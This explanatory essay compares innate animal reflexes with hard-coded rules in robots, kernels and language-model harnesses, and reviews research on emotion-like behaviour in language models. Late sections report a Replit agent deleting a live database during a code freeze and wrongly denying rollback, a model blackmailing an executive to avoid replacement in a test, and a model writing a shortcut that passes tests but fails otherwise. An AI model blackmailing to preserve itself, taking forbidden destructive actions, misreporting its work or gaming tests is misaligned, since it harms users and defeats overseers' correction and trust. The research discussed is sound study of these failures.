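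Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights are 100, 10 and 1. A robot with a low battery could take a short route to its charger and knock someone over on the way. The person's health changes by −1 and the robot's condition by +5, so the total is −100 + 5 = −95, and Fisher's rule forbids the route. A longer route harms nobody but benefits the robot slightly less, at +4, so the total is 4 and the robot may take it. The docking rule doesn't compare effects in this way, but it needs only one number. Fisher's formula needs an estimate for every effect on every person, and he admits that making it precise enough to use would be a long and complex job.

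### Brooks's layers

A machine can protect itself without a central plan. According to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), most AI researchers in the mid-1980s thought a mobile robot should have systems for sensing, planning and execution. Rodney Brooks, in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), divided the work by behaviour instead. He built a complete system that only avoided contact with objects, tested it thoroughly, and then added layers on top without altering it.

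The bottom layer of his robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a ring of twelve sonar sensors. One small program, or module, treated every object the sonars detected as a force pushing the robot away. The force fell with the square of the distance, so an object one metre away pushed four times as hard as one two metres away. The module added up the forces, and if the total was large enough, another module, called Runaway, moved the robot in the direction of their combined push. A third module stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. No module in this layer identified objects or planned a route.

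The second layer picked a new direction about every ten seconds, which made the robot wander. The third chose distant places and steered the robot towards them. Both could override the bottom layer's commands, but the bottom layer had no information about the other two and otherwise ran as before. If a higher layer was too slow to produce a command, the robot still moved out of people's way.

With only the bottom layer running, the robot found a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doorways and between rows of disk drives. If they walk behind the robot, one on its left and the other on its right, their sideways forces on it cancel and their forward forces add up.

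Someone who watched the herding might call the robot timid. One of Brooks's starting assumptions was that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment, and that the complexity may be something an observer ascribes to the creature. He described the robot in similar terms himself, writing that it sat in its empty space "contented". His evidence for the design was fairly modest. The robot had wandered for a few hours without hitting anything, but the people and objects moving around it were deliberately kept slow.

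Runaway resembles the mouse's escape more closely than the docking rule does, because it responds once a graded threat passes a threshold, and the direction of the threat determines where the robot goes. The robot could also get stuck when it chose a goal behind a wall, because the pull of the goal and the push of the wall could balance. To handle this, Brooks had included a module that started a search for a new goal whenever the robot had been idle for a few seconds.

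### Kernel panic

Programmers use the name "panic" for a routine that does almost the opposite of fleeing. It is part of the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the computer's memory and hardware. When the kernel detects an internal error from which it cannot safely recover, the routine displays a message and then halts or restarts the computer. In the first version of Linux, it printed the message and then repeated an empty loop for ever.

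The panic routine dates from an early version of Unix. Tom Van Vleck, who worked on an older operating system called Multics, told Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of Unix, that easily half the code he was writing handled error recovery. Ritchie replied that Unix had left all that out. In the exchange, reproduced in a Harvard reading list, he explained that the panic routine crashes the machine and "you holler down the hall" for someone to restart it. In the section *5.10 panic (2419)* of his commentary on the Unix source code, John Lions says the routine is in many cases "a fairly unsophisticated response to a straightforward problem". A more sophisticated response would have taken a lot more code. Before it stops, the routine writes data still waiting in memory to the disk.

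A kernel panic protects the user's data by halting the system. This may resemble an animal freezing, except that a halted kernel does nothing more, while a mouse that freezes can still run. The name "panic" has no effect on what the code does, and Microsoft calls its equivalent a stop error.

### "Business logic"

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares innate responses to "business logic", software engineers' term for the parts of a program that directly implement specific real-world requirements. His invented example is tax software that always attaches two particular forms for California and Texas, and another when a ledger reaches 500,000. Nobody could work out these rules from general principles, so a programmer has to add each one.

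Byrnes argues that genomes need something equivalent, because an animal must do many specific things to survive and reproduce in its own surroundings. His examples include vomiting, which requires the body to contract certain muscles and release certain hormones, and getting goosebumps when cold. An undernourished animal should feel hungry, but its body should also reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. He attributes such responses, including the mouse's flight from an overhead shadow, mainly to the brainstem and hypothalamus.

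The comparison works well for what these responses do. A particular trigger leads to a particular response, and neither the code nor the reflex includes the reason for it. Goosebumps help furry animals keep warm by raising their hair, and humans still get them despite having too little body hair to benefit much. Tax software would likewise keep attaching an abolished form until somebody edited the program.

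The comparison works less well for how the responses are stored and how they can change. Nav2, a free navigation system for robots, includes a battery check that anyone can read. In Nav2's *is_battery_low_condition.cpp*, a single line compares the battery's percentage with a minimum. The copyright notice names Intel Corporation and Sarthak Mittal, and a comment explains that one odd-looking instruction works around a fault in other software. The minimum is a separate setting, which a user can change without changing anything else. Nav2's documentation gives 0.5, or half charge, as an example.

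DNA affects behaviour only through development, and it has no author to consult and no explanatory comments like those in code. An engineer can raise a vacuum's docking threshold from 20 to 30 per cent charge in seconds without changing its steering or suction. A change to a mouse's DNA that raised its threshold for fleeing might also affect how it sleeps or eats, because a gene usually influences several traits.

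In a large program, a small edit can have distant effects, much as it can in a genome. Nav2, for example, needed its workaround because a change in another piece of software had caused a fault. But engineers can read every step between the edit and the fault, and they can design a program so that its parts can change separately, as Brooks did with his layers.

### Rules around a language model

A current language model has no docking rule in its weights, but the program that runs it is still ordinary code. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put several language models in charge of a small wheeled robot built on an iRobot base. In a repeating loop, the program gave the model information about the robot's surroundings, the model chose an action from a fixed list, and the robot carried it out. The list included driving, turning, taking a photograph, checking the battery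 and docking. In one task, the program limited each journey to four metres. Programmers wrote the loop, the list and the limit, but the choice of action depended on the model's weights and the text and images it received.

Early on, a model tried to drive the robot down stairs. It began to avoid stairs after the researchers told it that it was controlling a wheeled robot, but it often failed to tell them from ramps, and it drove off the edge when it moved closer to photograph some stairs as a warning. A cliff sensor can trigger a stop whatever the rest of the program is doing. Telling a model that its robot has wheels makes it more likely to avoid stairs, but it still has to recognise them and control the wheels.

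During development, the docking rule failed because the robot's dock had malfunctioned. The battery was running down, and the program kept sending the same instruction to dock. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, at first responded better than the rule could, reporting the failures and recommending that someone check the dock's power. After about twenty more attempts, with the battery at 19 per cent, it was writing pages of mock error messages, one of them headed "KERNEL PANIC", the name of an operating-system failure. No programmer had written a rule to produce these messages. This happened only once, and Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce it with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt, but did not escalate beyond that.

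Companies that deploy language models usually add permissions and filters. Permissions determine which files, accounts and tools the surrounding program lets the model use. If the code works properly, it blocks any other request, however the model words it. Filters check the model's input and output and can block either. Many filters use a second neural network to score the text, then apply a hard-coded rule that blocks anything scoring above a threshold. A developer can change that threshold as easily as the vacuum's battery threshold.

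No such setting controls the model's own refusals or its tendency to keep trying or give up. To change these behaviours, a developer usually has to rewrite the prompt or train the model further, then test whether they have changed.

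## How much behaviour a genome can specify

A cloned mouse inherits nothing that the original learned, whereas a copied network keeps all its training. DNA therefore seems less like a network's weights than like the recipe that produces them. One way to check is to compare how much information a genome can hold with how much would be needed to list a brain's connections.

### Genomes, brains and weights in bits

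| What | Assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Genome of the worm *C. elegans* | 10⁸ DNA letters, 2 bits each | 2 × 10⁸ bits (25 MB) |
| The worm's connections | A table of 302 × 302 neurons, 1 bit per pair | 9 × 10⁴ bits (11 KB) |
| Human genome | 3 × 10⁹ letters, 2 bits each | 6 × 10⁹ bits (0.75 GB) |
| The human brain's connections | 10¹⁴ connections, 37 bits each | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits (460 TB) |
| Weights of the language model Llama 3.1 405B | 4.05 × 10¹¹ weights, 16 bits each | 6.5 × 10¹² bits (810 GB) |
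| A training program | 20,000 lines of 50 characters, 8 bits each | 8 × 10⁶ bits (1 MB) |

The human figures follow the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). DNA has four letters, so each can carry at most 2 bits. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 10³ connections. Recording where one connection ends means identifying one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A list of every connection would be about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome. Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, which is slightly too high on his own figures. He calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

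Small animals may have genomes large enough to list every connection between their neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the worm's genome could hold its table of connections many times over. But a mouse has a genome of about human size and roughly 70 million neurons, so on Zador's other assumptions its list would be about 300 times too long to fit.

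These sums overstate how much DNA is available for wiring the brain, because they count all of it. They also wrongly treat every connection as independent of the others. If each neuron joined its four nearest neighbours, for example, one short rule would describe a brain of any size. The calculation therefore shows that the genome cannot contain a list of every connection, but it does not show how much information a working brain needs.

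The language model in the table is one that Meta released in 2024. Newer open models outperform it, but its name includes its number of weights, 405 billion. These weights take up about a thousand times as much space as the human genome. The length of the training program is a guess that leaves out the operating system and the general-purpose software libraries it relies on. Even if the guess is ten times too low, the program is still much smaller than the weights it produces.

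In relative size, then, DNA looks like the recipe, but it differs from a training program in what it contains. The program contains nothing about danger, and running it on records of chess games would produce a chess player. A language model learns about danger from its training text. The mouse's DNA does contain information about danger, because selection kept the growth rules that connect a dark expanding shape to running.

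### Zador's argument for innate structure

Zador begins with how quickly animals become competent. Spiders are born ready to hunt, a colt walks within hours, and a squirrel jumps between trees within months. The neural networks of 2019 needed far more practice. One system that answered questions about pictures trained on more than 10 million question-answer pairs. A child would have to ask a question every second for months to hear that many answers.

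Many AI researchers thought that animals must have a better way of learning from unlabelled experience. Zador doubted that this could be the whole explanation, since some animals function well after 100,000 seconds of life, or just over a day. He concluded that most animal behaviour is innate. He argued that natural selection would favour innate behaviour over learned behaviour if both ended up equally good. A species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth will outcompete one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up, because more of its young survive that month.

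Some of his evidence comes from deer mice. Related species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. Nobody appears to have tried fostering to test the freezing and fleeing of prairie and oldfield mice, but the burrows show that a complex difference between such species can persist when pups are raised by another species.

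Innate behaviour has to be encoded in the genome, which is too small to list every connection in the brain, so Zador infers that the genome holds rules for wiring. He also suggests, more speculatively, that this limit is useful because only general rules fit, and general rules are more likely to work in new situations. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so the human genome could have been bigger. This is weak support because much of a very large genome consists of repeated sequences with no known function, and its length is a poor guide to how many useful wiring instructions selection could maintain.

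### A small network that generates a larger one

Zador's laboratory tested the idea on artificial networks. Shuvaev and colleagues used a "p-network" (for phenotype), which performs a task, and a much smaller "g-network" (for genome), which generates the p-network's weights. For recognising handwritten digits, the method works like this:

1. The program gives the p-network random weights and trains it briefly, on 10,000 images.
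2. Every neuron in the p-network has a label of ten binary digits. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs one number, its estimate of the weight between them. The program trains it to match the weights that the p-network has just learned.
3. The g-network generates a full set of weights, which replace the p-network's own.
4. The p-network trains again from this new starting point, and the cycle repeats 500 times.

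The g-network has too few weights to store the p-network's, so it can reproduce them only if they follow some pattern. Over many cycles, the p-network's weights become both useful and regular. Shuvaev and colleagues state the aim as minimising J = E₀(G) + γH(G), where E₀ is the p-network's error before its own training, H is the size of the genome G, and γ sets how much size counts. In practice, they chose a genome size and then reduced the error.

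| Task | Weights in p-network | Compression | Before learning | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% |
| *BeamRider*, a shooting game | 3.3 million | 492-fold | Near the trained score | – |
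| Making a simulated cheetah run | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Near the trained score | – |

When the researchers shuffled the weights that the g-network had generated for classifying digits, accuracy before learning fell to 10 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The g-network had therefore captured where each weight belongs as well as the weights' typical sizes.

A simple survival model shows why this might matter to an animal. At each time step, the animal's chance of being alive is multiplied by 1 − α(1 − c), where c is the share of correct responses and α is how dangerous mistakes are. Suppose, with an invented α of 0.1, that one animal starts at 94 per cent correct and another at 10 per cent, and that neither improves. After ten steps, the first has a 94 per cent chance of being alive and the second has a 39 per cent chance, so even if the second could learn, it might die first.

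The simulated cheetah is the best evidence for Zador's claim that the bottleneck is useful. Without compression, it often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. With compression, it ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, both versions did badly at first, but the compressed version recovered much faster because the other had to unlearn these ways of moving.

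Results on transfer to new images were mixed. A g-network trained on the digits slightly slowed a p-network learning to recognise clothing. One trained on the photographs cut training on house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the p-network's weights gave the same reduction, but the g-network had only a ninety-second as many parameters. The benefit came from the early layers, which detect simple features. When only the first layer was transferred through the g-network, performance reached 50 per cent in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 when that layer was copied directly. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

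The compressed networks also performed better at the start, but they did not learn faster. On the photographs, they followed the same learning curve as a random network but started further along it. Built-in wiring can speed learning in other cases. Zador told Nautilus, in *Why AI Needs a Genome* (2021), that a student in his laboratory had given a simulated worm a circuit of about two dozen neurons copied from *C. elegans*, and that the circuit made the worm learn to swim much faster.

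Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge a serious gap in their method as a model of evolution. What the p-network learns in one cycle directly changes the genome for the next, as if a mouse that learned to avoid foxes could pass the lesson on through its genes. They accepted this because ordinary evolution would have been much slower to simulate. They also used separate g-networks for each layer, and the compression fell far short of the brain's. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, co-author Alexei Koulakov puts the compression needed for the human cortex at 400,000-fold. The same announcement describes the algorithm as "untrained", which is true only of the p-network when it first receives its weights, since the g-network had been through 500 rounds of training.

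In later work, the genome specifies less, or specifies it less exactly. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), the genome specifies a range of likely strengths for the connections between any two types of cell, and each brain's connection strengths are drawn at random from those ranges. This is closer to nature, where even genetically identical animals have different brains.

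In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (June 2026), Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues applied the idea of a genomic bottleneck to networks that need memory. In one task, a network had to track whether the last N digits in a stream of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. They trained a module of 20 to 80 neurons for N = 2, froze it, and added another copy each time N went up by one. The wiring inside each copy stayed fixed, as in a "reservoir", a network in which only the output connections learn, but the links between copies had to differ.

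With 80 neurons per module, each link has 80 × 80 = 6,400 weights, so the 38 links needed to reach N = 40 have about 243,000. A g-network with three layers of 16 neurons could generate all these weights, and it hardly grew as N increased. For smaller modules, the generated links coped better with random damage than directly trained links. But the g-network generated only these links, standard training set the g-network's own weights, and some runs were slow to start learning. The experiment shows that a small genome can produce useful wiring for a repetitive structure, which is easier than producing an animal's whole brain.

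### Eleven genes that grow a reflex

The g-network skips development because it calculates each weight in one step. Astor and Adami's *Development and Evolution of Neural Networks in an Artificial Chemistry* (1998) describes a simulation in which a network has to grow, on a grid of hexagons through which chemicals spread. The simulation starts with one neuron in the middle, two sensors (one for food and one for a bell) and an output cell that triggers a salivary gland.

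Every neuron carries the same genome of 11 genes, which Astor and Adami wrote by hand. Each gene has a condition and an action, like the docking rule of a robot vacuum. The conditions mostly concern chemicals inside the cell, whose concentrations determine how strongly the gene acts. For example, a condition might add two concentrations and multiply the sum by a third concentration. If these are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, the result is (0.3 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.4, so the gene acts at 40 per cent of full strength.

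Genes 1 to 4 build the network. Gene 1 works only in the first neuron, and only if an internal protein is absent and a chemical from one of the sensors has reached the cell. It then makes the neuron divide into other cell types and grow a fibre towards the sensor. It also makes the missing protein, which switches gene 1 off. Gene 5 keeps that protein in production, so gene 1 stays off permanently. Genes 2 to 4 act similarly in the new cells, until fibres connect the sensors to the gland.

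The fixed reflex needs only one more gene. Gene 6 excites a cell when a signal reaches it, so food at the sensor leads to activity at the gland. (Astor and Adami's explanation credits gene 5 with this, but in their printed genome only gene 6 does the exciting, which suggests a slip.)

The other five genes allow conditioning, the kind of learning Pavlov found when his dogs began to salivate at a signal that had come before food. Genes 8 and 9 delay the bell's signal so that it arrives at the same time as the food's signal. Gene 10 multiplies the two signals, so one particular cell makes a chemical only if both are present. Gene 11 excites that cell for as long as the chemical remains. Gene 7 then combines the cell's activity with a new ring of the bell, and the gland responds even without food. The chemical slowly spreads away, so if the bell keeps ringing without food, the response fades.

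Each gene specifies what a cell should do in certain chemical conditions. No gene contains the instruction "salivate at food"; that reflex appears once the cells have grown into place. The learned response to the bell is stored outside the genome, in the concentration of a chemical, so a second network grown from the same genes would have the reflex but would not respond to the bell.

The example is tiny, and its designers knew what they wanted it to do. They placed the sensors and the gland in advance, so the genome did not have to produce an eye or a mouth. They also set up a system for evolving genomes on volunteers' computers over the internet, but that system did not produce the conditioning network. The network shows that a short genome can specify both an instinct and a capacity to learn, but it provides little evidence about how readily evolution would produce such a genome.

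### The genome as a generative model

Four genes that build a network by switching one another's effects on and off are simple enough to read like a program, but real genomes are not. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) argue against "program", which suggests clear instructions carried out in order, and "blueprint", which suggests that each part of the genome matches a part of the body. They consider "recipe" better, because much of what happens in baking depends on chemistry and physics, but they find it too vague to calculate with.

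They compare the genome instead to part of a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to produce new examples of something, such as pictures of horses. Its first half, the encoder, compresses each training picture into a narrow layer that holds only a few numbers. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds a horse from those numbers. Because the numbers describe ranges rather than exact values, the decoder can later produce horses that were in none of the pictures. In the comparison, evolution is the encoder, the genome is the narrow layer, and the developing embryo is the decoder.

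Genes regulate one another through proteins that bind more or less strongly to particular stretches of DNA, and Mitchell and Cheney treat these strengths as the weights of a network. In their proposal, DNA holds something like weights, but they belong to the network of genes inside each cell. The network of neurons that makes a mouse run has its own connection strengths, which the gene network only helped to build. Shuvaev's g-network has the same relation to the p-network.

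The comparison also helps explain how evolution could change a mouse's threshold for fleeing and little else, even though a gene usually affects several traits. Programs that generate faces have a similar structure, yet their users can often make a face older without removing its glasses, because age and glasses correspond to different combinations of the numbers in the narrow layer. Animal breeders likewise change one trait while keeping the averages of others the same. Evolution could have done this in the oldfield mouse by favouring a combination of many small genetic differences whose side effects cancelled out.

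Mitchell and Cheney offer an analogy without an experiment, and they list places where it fails. One is that an embryo builds its own decoder as it grows. The most relevant here is that an artificial network usually starts from random weights and has to learn its compressed model, whereas every animal inherits one that evolution produced.

Another objection is that the genome alone cannot contain the model. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* calls genomic "encoding" a metaphor, because outside factors can redirect development without changing the DNA. The mice that spent a week in darkness are an example. Mitchell and Cheney accept that the fertilised egg could count as part of the model, but the egg does not contain the light either. The analogy works best for traits that members of a species share when they grow up in their usual surroundings.

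### What a language model's weights store

A developer can transfer a language model's weights directly, without encoding them in anything like a genome. For a model with 405 billion weights, the developer can copy every one unchanged, or use them all as the starting point for further training. In 2019, Zador drew the same contrast between animals and networks that begin a new task with the weights from an old one.

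He also argued that training a network takes the place of both evolution and individual learning, and that "supervised evolution" would describe it about as well as "supervised learning". For a language model, this means that the same weights store, without any separation, two kinds of things that an animal would keep apart. They hold particular facts, such as the plot of a novel, which a person could only learn during life, and broad tendencies, such as continuing a scene about a fire with people running, which look more like instincts.

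Language models have no genomic bottleneck, so their built-in responses can also be about a wider range of things. Growth rules can wire a mouse to run from a dark expanding shape, but they cannot tie that response to the idea of a hawk. A language model can have a built-in response to any threat that people have written about, including recent ones such as the deletion of a computer file.

Llama 3.1's weights do compress its training text, though less severely. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion words or parts of words. At four characters each, that is 60 terabytes, about 74 times the size of the weights. The model therefore cannot have memorised everything and has to rely on general patterns for much of it. But this compression happens when one network learns from text, and it does not reduce what that network passes on.

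Nautilus claimed, in an article supported by Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (where Zador is a professor), that AI lacks a genome and so comes with no "scripted behavioral wisdom". Language models do lack a genome, since nothing in them corresponds to a short inherited code for wiring. But it is misleading to say they come with no such wisdom, because pretraining gives a model many responses before anyone uses it.

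Researchers can test where such a response came from by withholding part of a network's training text, as Narushima and colleagues withheld light from mice. For example, they can run the same training program on text without stories in which people panic. If the response disappears, the program alone was not enough to produce it.

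## Panic and desperation in language models trained on human text

If pretraining gives a language model responses to every danger people have written about, some of those responses should appear when its work goes badly. Several models have produced text that reads like panic. The evidence about the cause ranges from a coding agent's apology to experiments on a model's internal activity.

### Gemini and the weak Pokémon

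In 2025, an independent developer, Joel Zhang, connected Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro to the video game *Pokémon Blue* and streamed its play on Twitch. The player leads a team of creatures through towns and caves. Each creature has limited health and "power points", which its moves use up. Zhang's program sent the model a screenshot and data from the game's memory, then turned its replies into button presses. The model could also call a "pathfinder", another copy of Gemini prompted to plan routes.

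Comanici, Bieber and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemini 2.5*, Google's technical report on the model, that when the model's team ran low on health or power points, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it had to heal the team or escape from the cave immediately. Its play also seemed to get worse, and for whole stretches it did not use the pathfinder tool, which was still available. This happened often enough for viewers in the Twitch chat to notice. The passage is headed "Agent Panic", but Comanici and colleagues write only that the model simulates panic.

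They do not report how many of these episodes occurred, or compare the model's play with strong and weak teams in the same cave. They say only that panic "appears to correlate" with worse reasoning, but a blog post, *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), describes stressful situations as the cause of the worse play. The observations cannot establish this, because a team is often weak after a long time in a difficult cave, where any player is more likely to get lost.

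Another possible explanation is how Zhang's program managed the model's input. Every 100 turns, it replaced the model's recent actions with a summary, which stayed in the input along with a list of goals. Comanici and colleagues describe a failure called context poisoning, in which a false statement enters the goals and summaries and the model keeps acting on it. For example, Gemini spent many hours trying to get tea for a thirsty guard, although the tea exists only in later remakes of the game.

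Alarmed sentences could persist in the same way. After twenty sentences about the need to heal, another is a likely continuation, and the model may stop using the pathfinder because no recent text mentions it. An experimenter could test this by saving the game during an episode and deleting the alarmed sentences from the input while leaving the team weak. If the model began to use the pathfinder again, repetition would explain the lapse better than the danger itself.

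Also, only the Pokémon were in danger. When a whole team faints, the player loses half their money and returns to the nearest healing centre, but nothing happens to the model. The episodes are therefore poor evidence of an instinct for self-preservation, whatever caused them.

### The Replit agent's explanation

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and a freeze on all changes was in force. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked over empty queries. In one reply, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, it wrote that it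 had "panicked instead of thinking".

The agent's own report that it panicked is weak evidence of what happened inside it. The agent produced the report after the deletion, for a user who wanted to know why his data had gone. A language model can generate a plausible motive from the conversation alone, regardless of its earlier internal state, and people often say "I panicked" after destroying months of work. Lemkin had also pressed the agent hard. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin asked it to write a grovelling letter of apology.

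Chatbots will even explain mistakes they have not made. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a user accused ChatGPT of telling her to plant her radishes too late. ChatGPT had given no such advice, but it apologised and made up a reason for having given it. The Replit agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database with the platform's rollback function. Lemkin could check this claim, and he went on to recover the data.

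The agent's internal activity might still have been unusual before the deletion, but its later explanation cannot show that. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and beginning work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. These limits are in the surrounding program, so they work whether or not anything like panic occurs in the model.

### Gemma under repeated rejection

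Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, used a repeatable method to study distress in language models. They gave models a task, such as a number puzzle with no solution, and rejected each answer. Some conversations lasted eight rounds, with neutral rejections such as "No, that's not right." Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the distress in each answer from 0 to 10, and a second judge gave similar scores.

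Gemma, Google's family of openly released models, had the highest scores. Its version with 27 billion weights scored 5 or more, which meant strong negative emotion, in more than 70 per cent of the eight-round conversations. The worst answers broke down into capital letters and rows of emojis. Gemini models also showed distress, but their answers did not break down in this way. Models from other companies, including Claude, GPT and Grok, scored 5 or more in less than 1 per cent of conversations.

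To find out where the difference came from, Soligo and colleagues compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Gemma and two other families, Qwen and OLMo. Pretrained models do not reliably answer questions, so the researchers gave each model the opening of an answer to continue. Some openings for the number puzzles stopped before any distress appeared. Post-trained Gemma expressed strong distress in 6 per cent of its continuations of these openings, compared with 2 per cent for pretrained Gemma and 0 per cent for post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

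The pretrained versions of all three families were broadly similar. Each had apparently gained some tendency to write distressed text from pretraining, and later training strengthened this tendency in Gemma and weakened it in the others. This is a little like the two deer mice, which both freeze and flee but differ in how readily they flee.

Further training nearly removed the behaviour. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma to make calm answers more likely, using 280 pairs that each matched a calm answer with a frustrated one to the same puzzle. Across all their tests, the share of answers scoring 5 or more fell from 35 to 0.3 per cent. Reassuring messages in the prompt were less effective, and 10.5 per cent of answers to impossible puzzles still scored that high.

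Retraining also weakened the signs of negative emotion in the model's internal activity, so it changed more than the model's wording. Still, Soligo and colleagues warn that training more capable models not to express distress might leave its cause in place. In their main tests, they rejected Gemma's answers but did not threaten it, so the tests measured something closer to frustration than fear.

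### How a text predictor learns about fear

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, explain why pretraining would produce such tendencies. A model can better predict what a person in a text will do next if it keeps track of that person's emotions. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one.

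After "she smelled smoke and", "ran" is likely if the story has shown that the woman is frightened, but "opened the oven" may be more likely if she is cooking dinner. A network with an internal pattern for fear, which links frightening situations to what frightened people do, will predict such stories better. Training penalises poor predictions, so it favours that pattern even though no programmer specified it.

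In post-training, developers teach the model to play a helpful and honest character, the assistant, but they cannot describe every situation it will meet. In situations they have not covered, the model falls back on what it has learned about people. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares the model to a method actor, whose ideas about a character's emotions affect the performance. When the assistant keeps failing at a task, the model may therefore make it act as a desperate person would.

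A direct test of this explanation would be to pretrain a model on text without any frightened or desperate people, but that would mean discarding most novels and much history. Anthropic's researchers have weaker but useful evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose emotion patterns they found came from pretraining. Post-training changed how strongly these patterns became active, increasing activity for "gloomy" and "reflective" and reducing it for "enthusiastic" and "exasperated".

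### 171 emotion vectors

To find these patterns, Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "afraid", "calm" and "desperate". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote one-paragraph stories in which a character felt each emotion. It wrote 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 in all.

The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers that the network computes at each word. They averaged these over each story from the fiftieth token (a word or part of a word), by which point the emotion should have been clear. Then they averaged over all the stories for an emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions:

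v(afraid) = average activations for "afraid" − average activations for all emotions

The result is a list of numbers called an emotion vector. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has only three activations. They average (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) on the frightened stories and (0.3, 0.2, 0.6) across all emotions, so the "afraid" vector is (0.6, 0, −0.1). To measure fear in a new text, the researchers multiply its activations by the matching numbers in the vector and add up the results. A text with activations (1.0, 0.4, 0.2) scores 0.6 + 0 − 0.02 = 0.58, while one with (0.2, 0.4, 0.7) scores only 0.05. Sofroniew's team also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text, to make the vectors less sensitive to things unrelated to emotion.

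The "afraid" vector was made from stories about fear, so it might respond only to frightening words. To test this, the researchers wrote a message in which a user has taken some Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, for back pain, and varied only the number of milligrams. They measured the vectors' activity just before the model began its reply. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

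In another version, a cheerful user reports that the pain has gone and asks for more tablets. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" vector was more active in the later stages of the network's calculation, but not in the early ones. The user expressed no fear, so the vector was responding to what the number meant in that sentence.

The vectors also affect the model's preferences. The researchers asked it to choose between two activities at a time, from a set of 64, and rated each activity from its wins and losses, as in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then steered the model by adding a vector to its activations while it read about an activity. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

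Sofroniew and colleagues call the overall effect "functional emotions". They don't claim that the model feels anything, and they found no activity that persistently stores the assistant's mood. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. If Claude writes a story about a frightened child, they represent the child's fear, and they may return to representing the assistant's emotions when the story ends. The model could still keep track of the assistant's mood by attending to earlier parts of the conversation.

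### Blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, the model acts as Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The model reads company emails showing that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. It can threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancels the replacement.

Anthropic reports that the "desperate" vector first became active on emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his secret, where it represented his desperation. Its activity rose again as the model wrote Alex's reasoning, and peaked when Alex considered the seven minutes left and chose blackmail. The activity returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails.

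This sequence alone could be a coincidence, so the researchers steered the model. Without steering, it used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of similar scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this to 72 per cent, while steering the opposite way reduced it to 0. In one run with "calm" suppressed, the model wrote "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." The tests used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic never released, and the released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

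Other vectors had less obvious effects. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Suppressing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. Nervousness seems to have restrained the model, much as it might restrain a person considering a crime. If blackmail were simply a frightened reaction to being replaced, less nervousness should have reduced it.

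The other main experiment used programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within a very short time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then found a mathematical property shared by all the lists in the tests, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" vector rose after each failure, peaked while the model was considering the shortcut, and fell once the tests passed.

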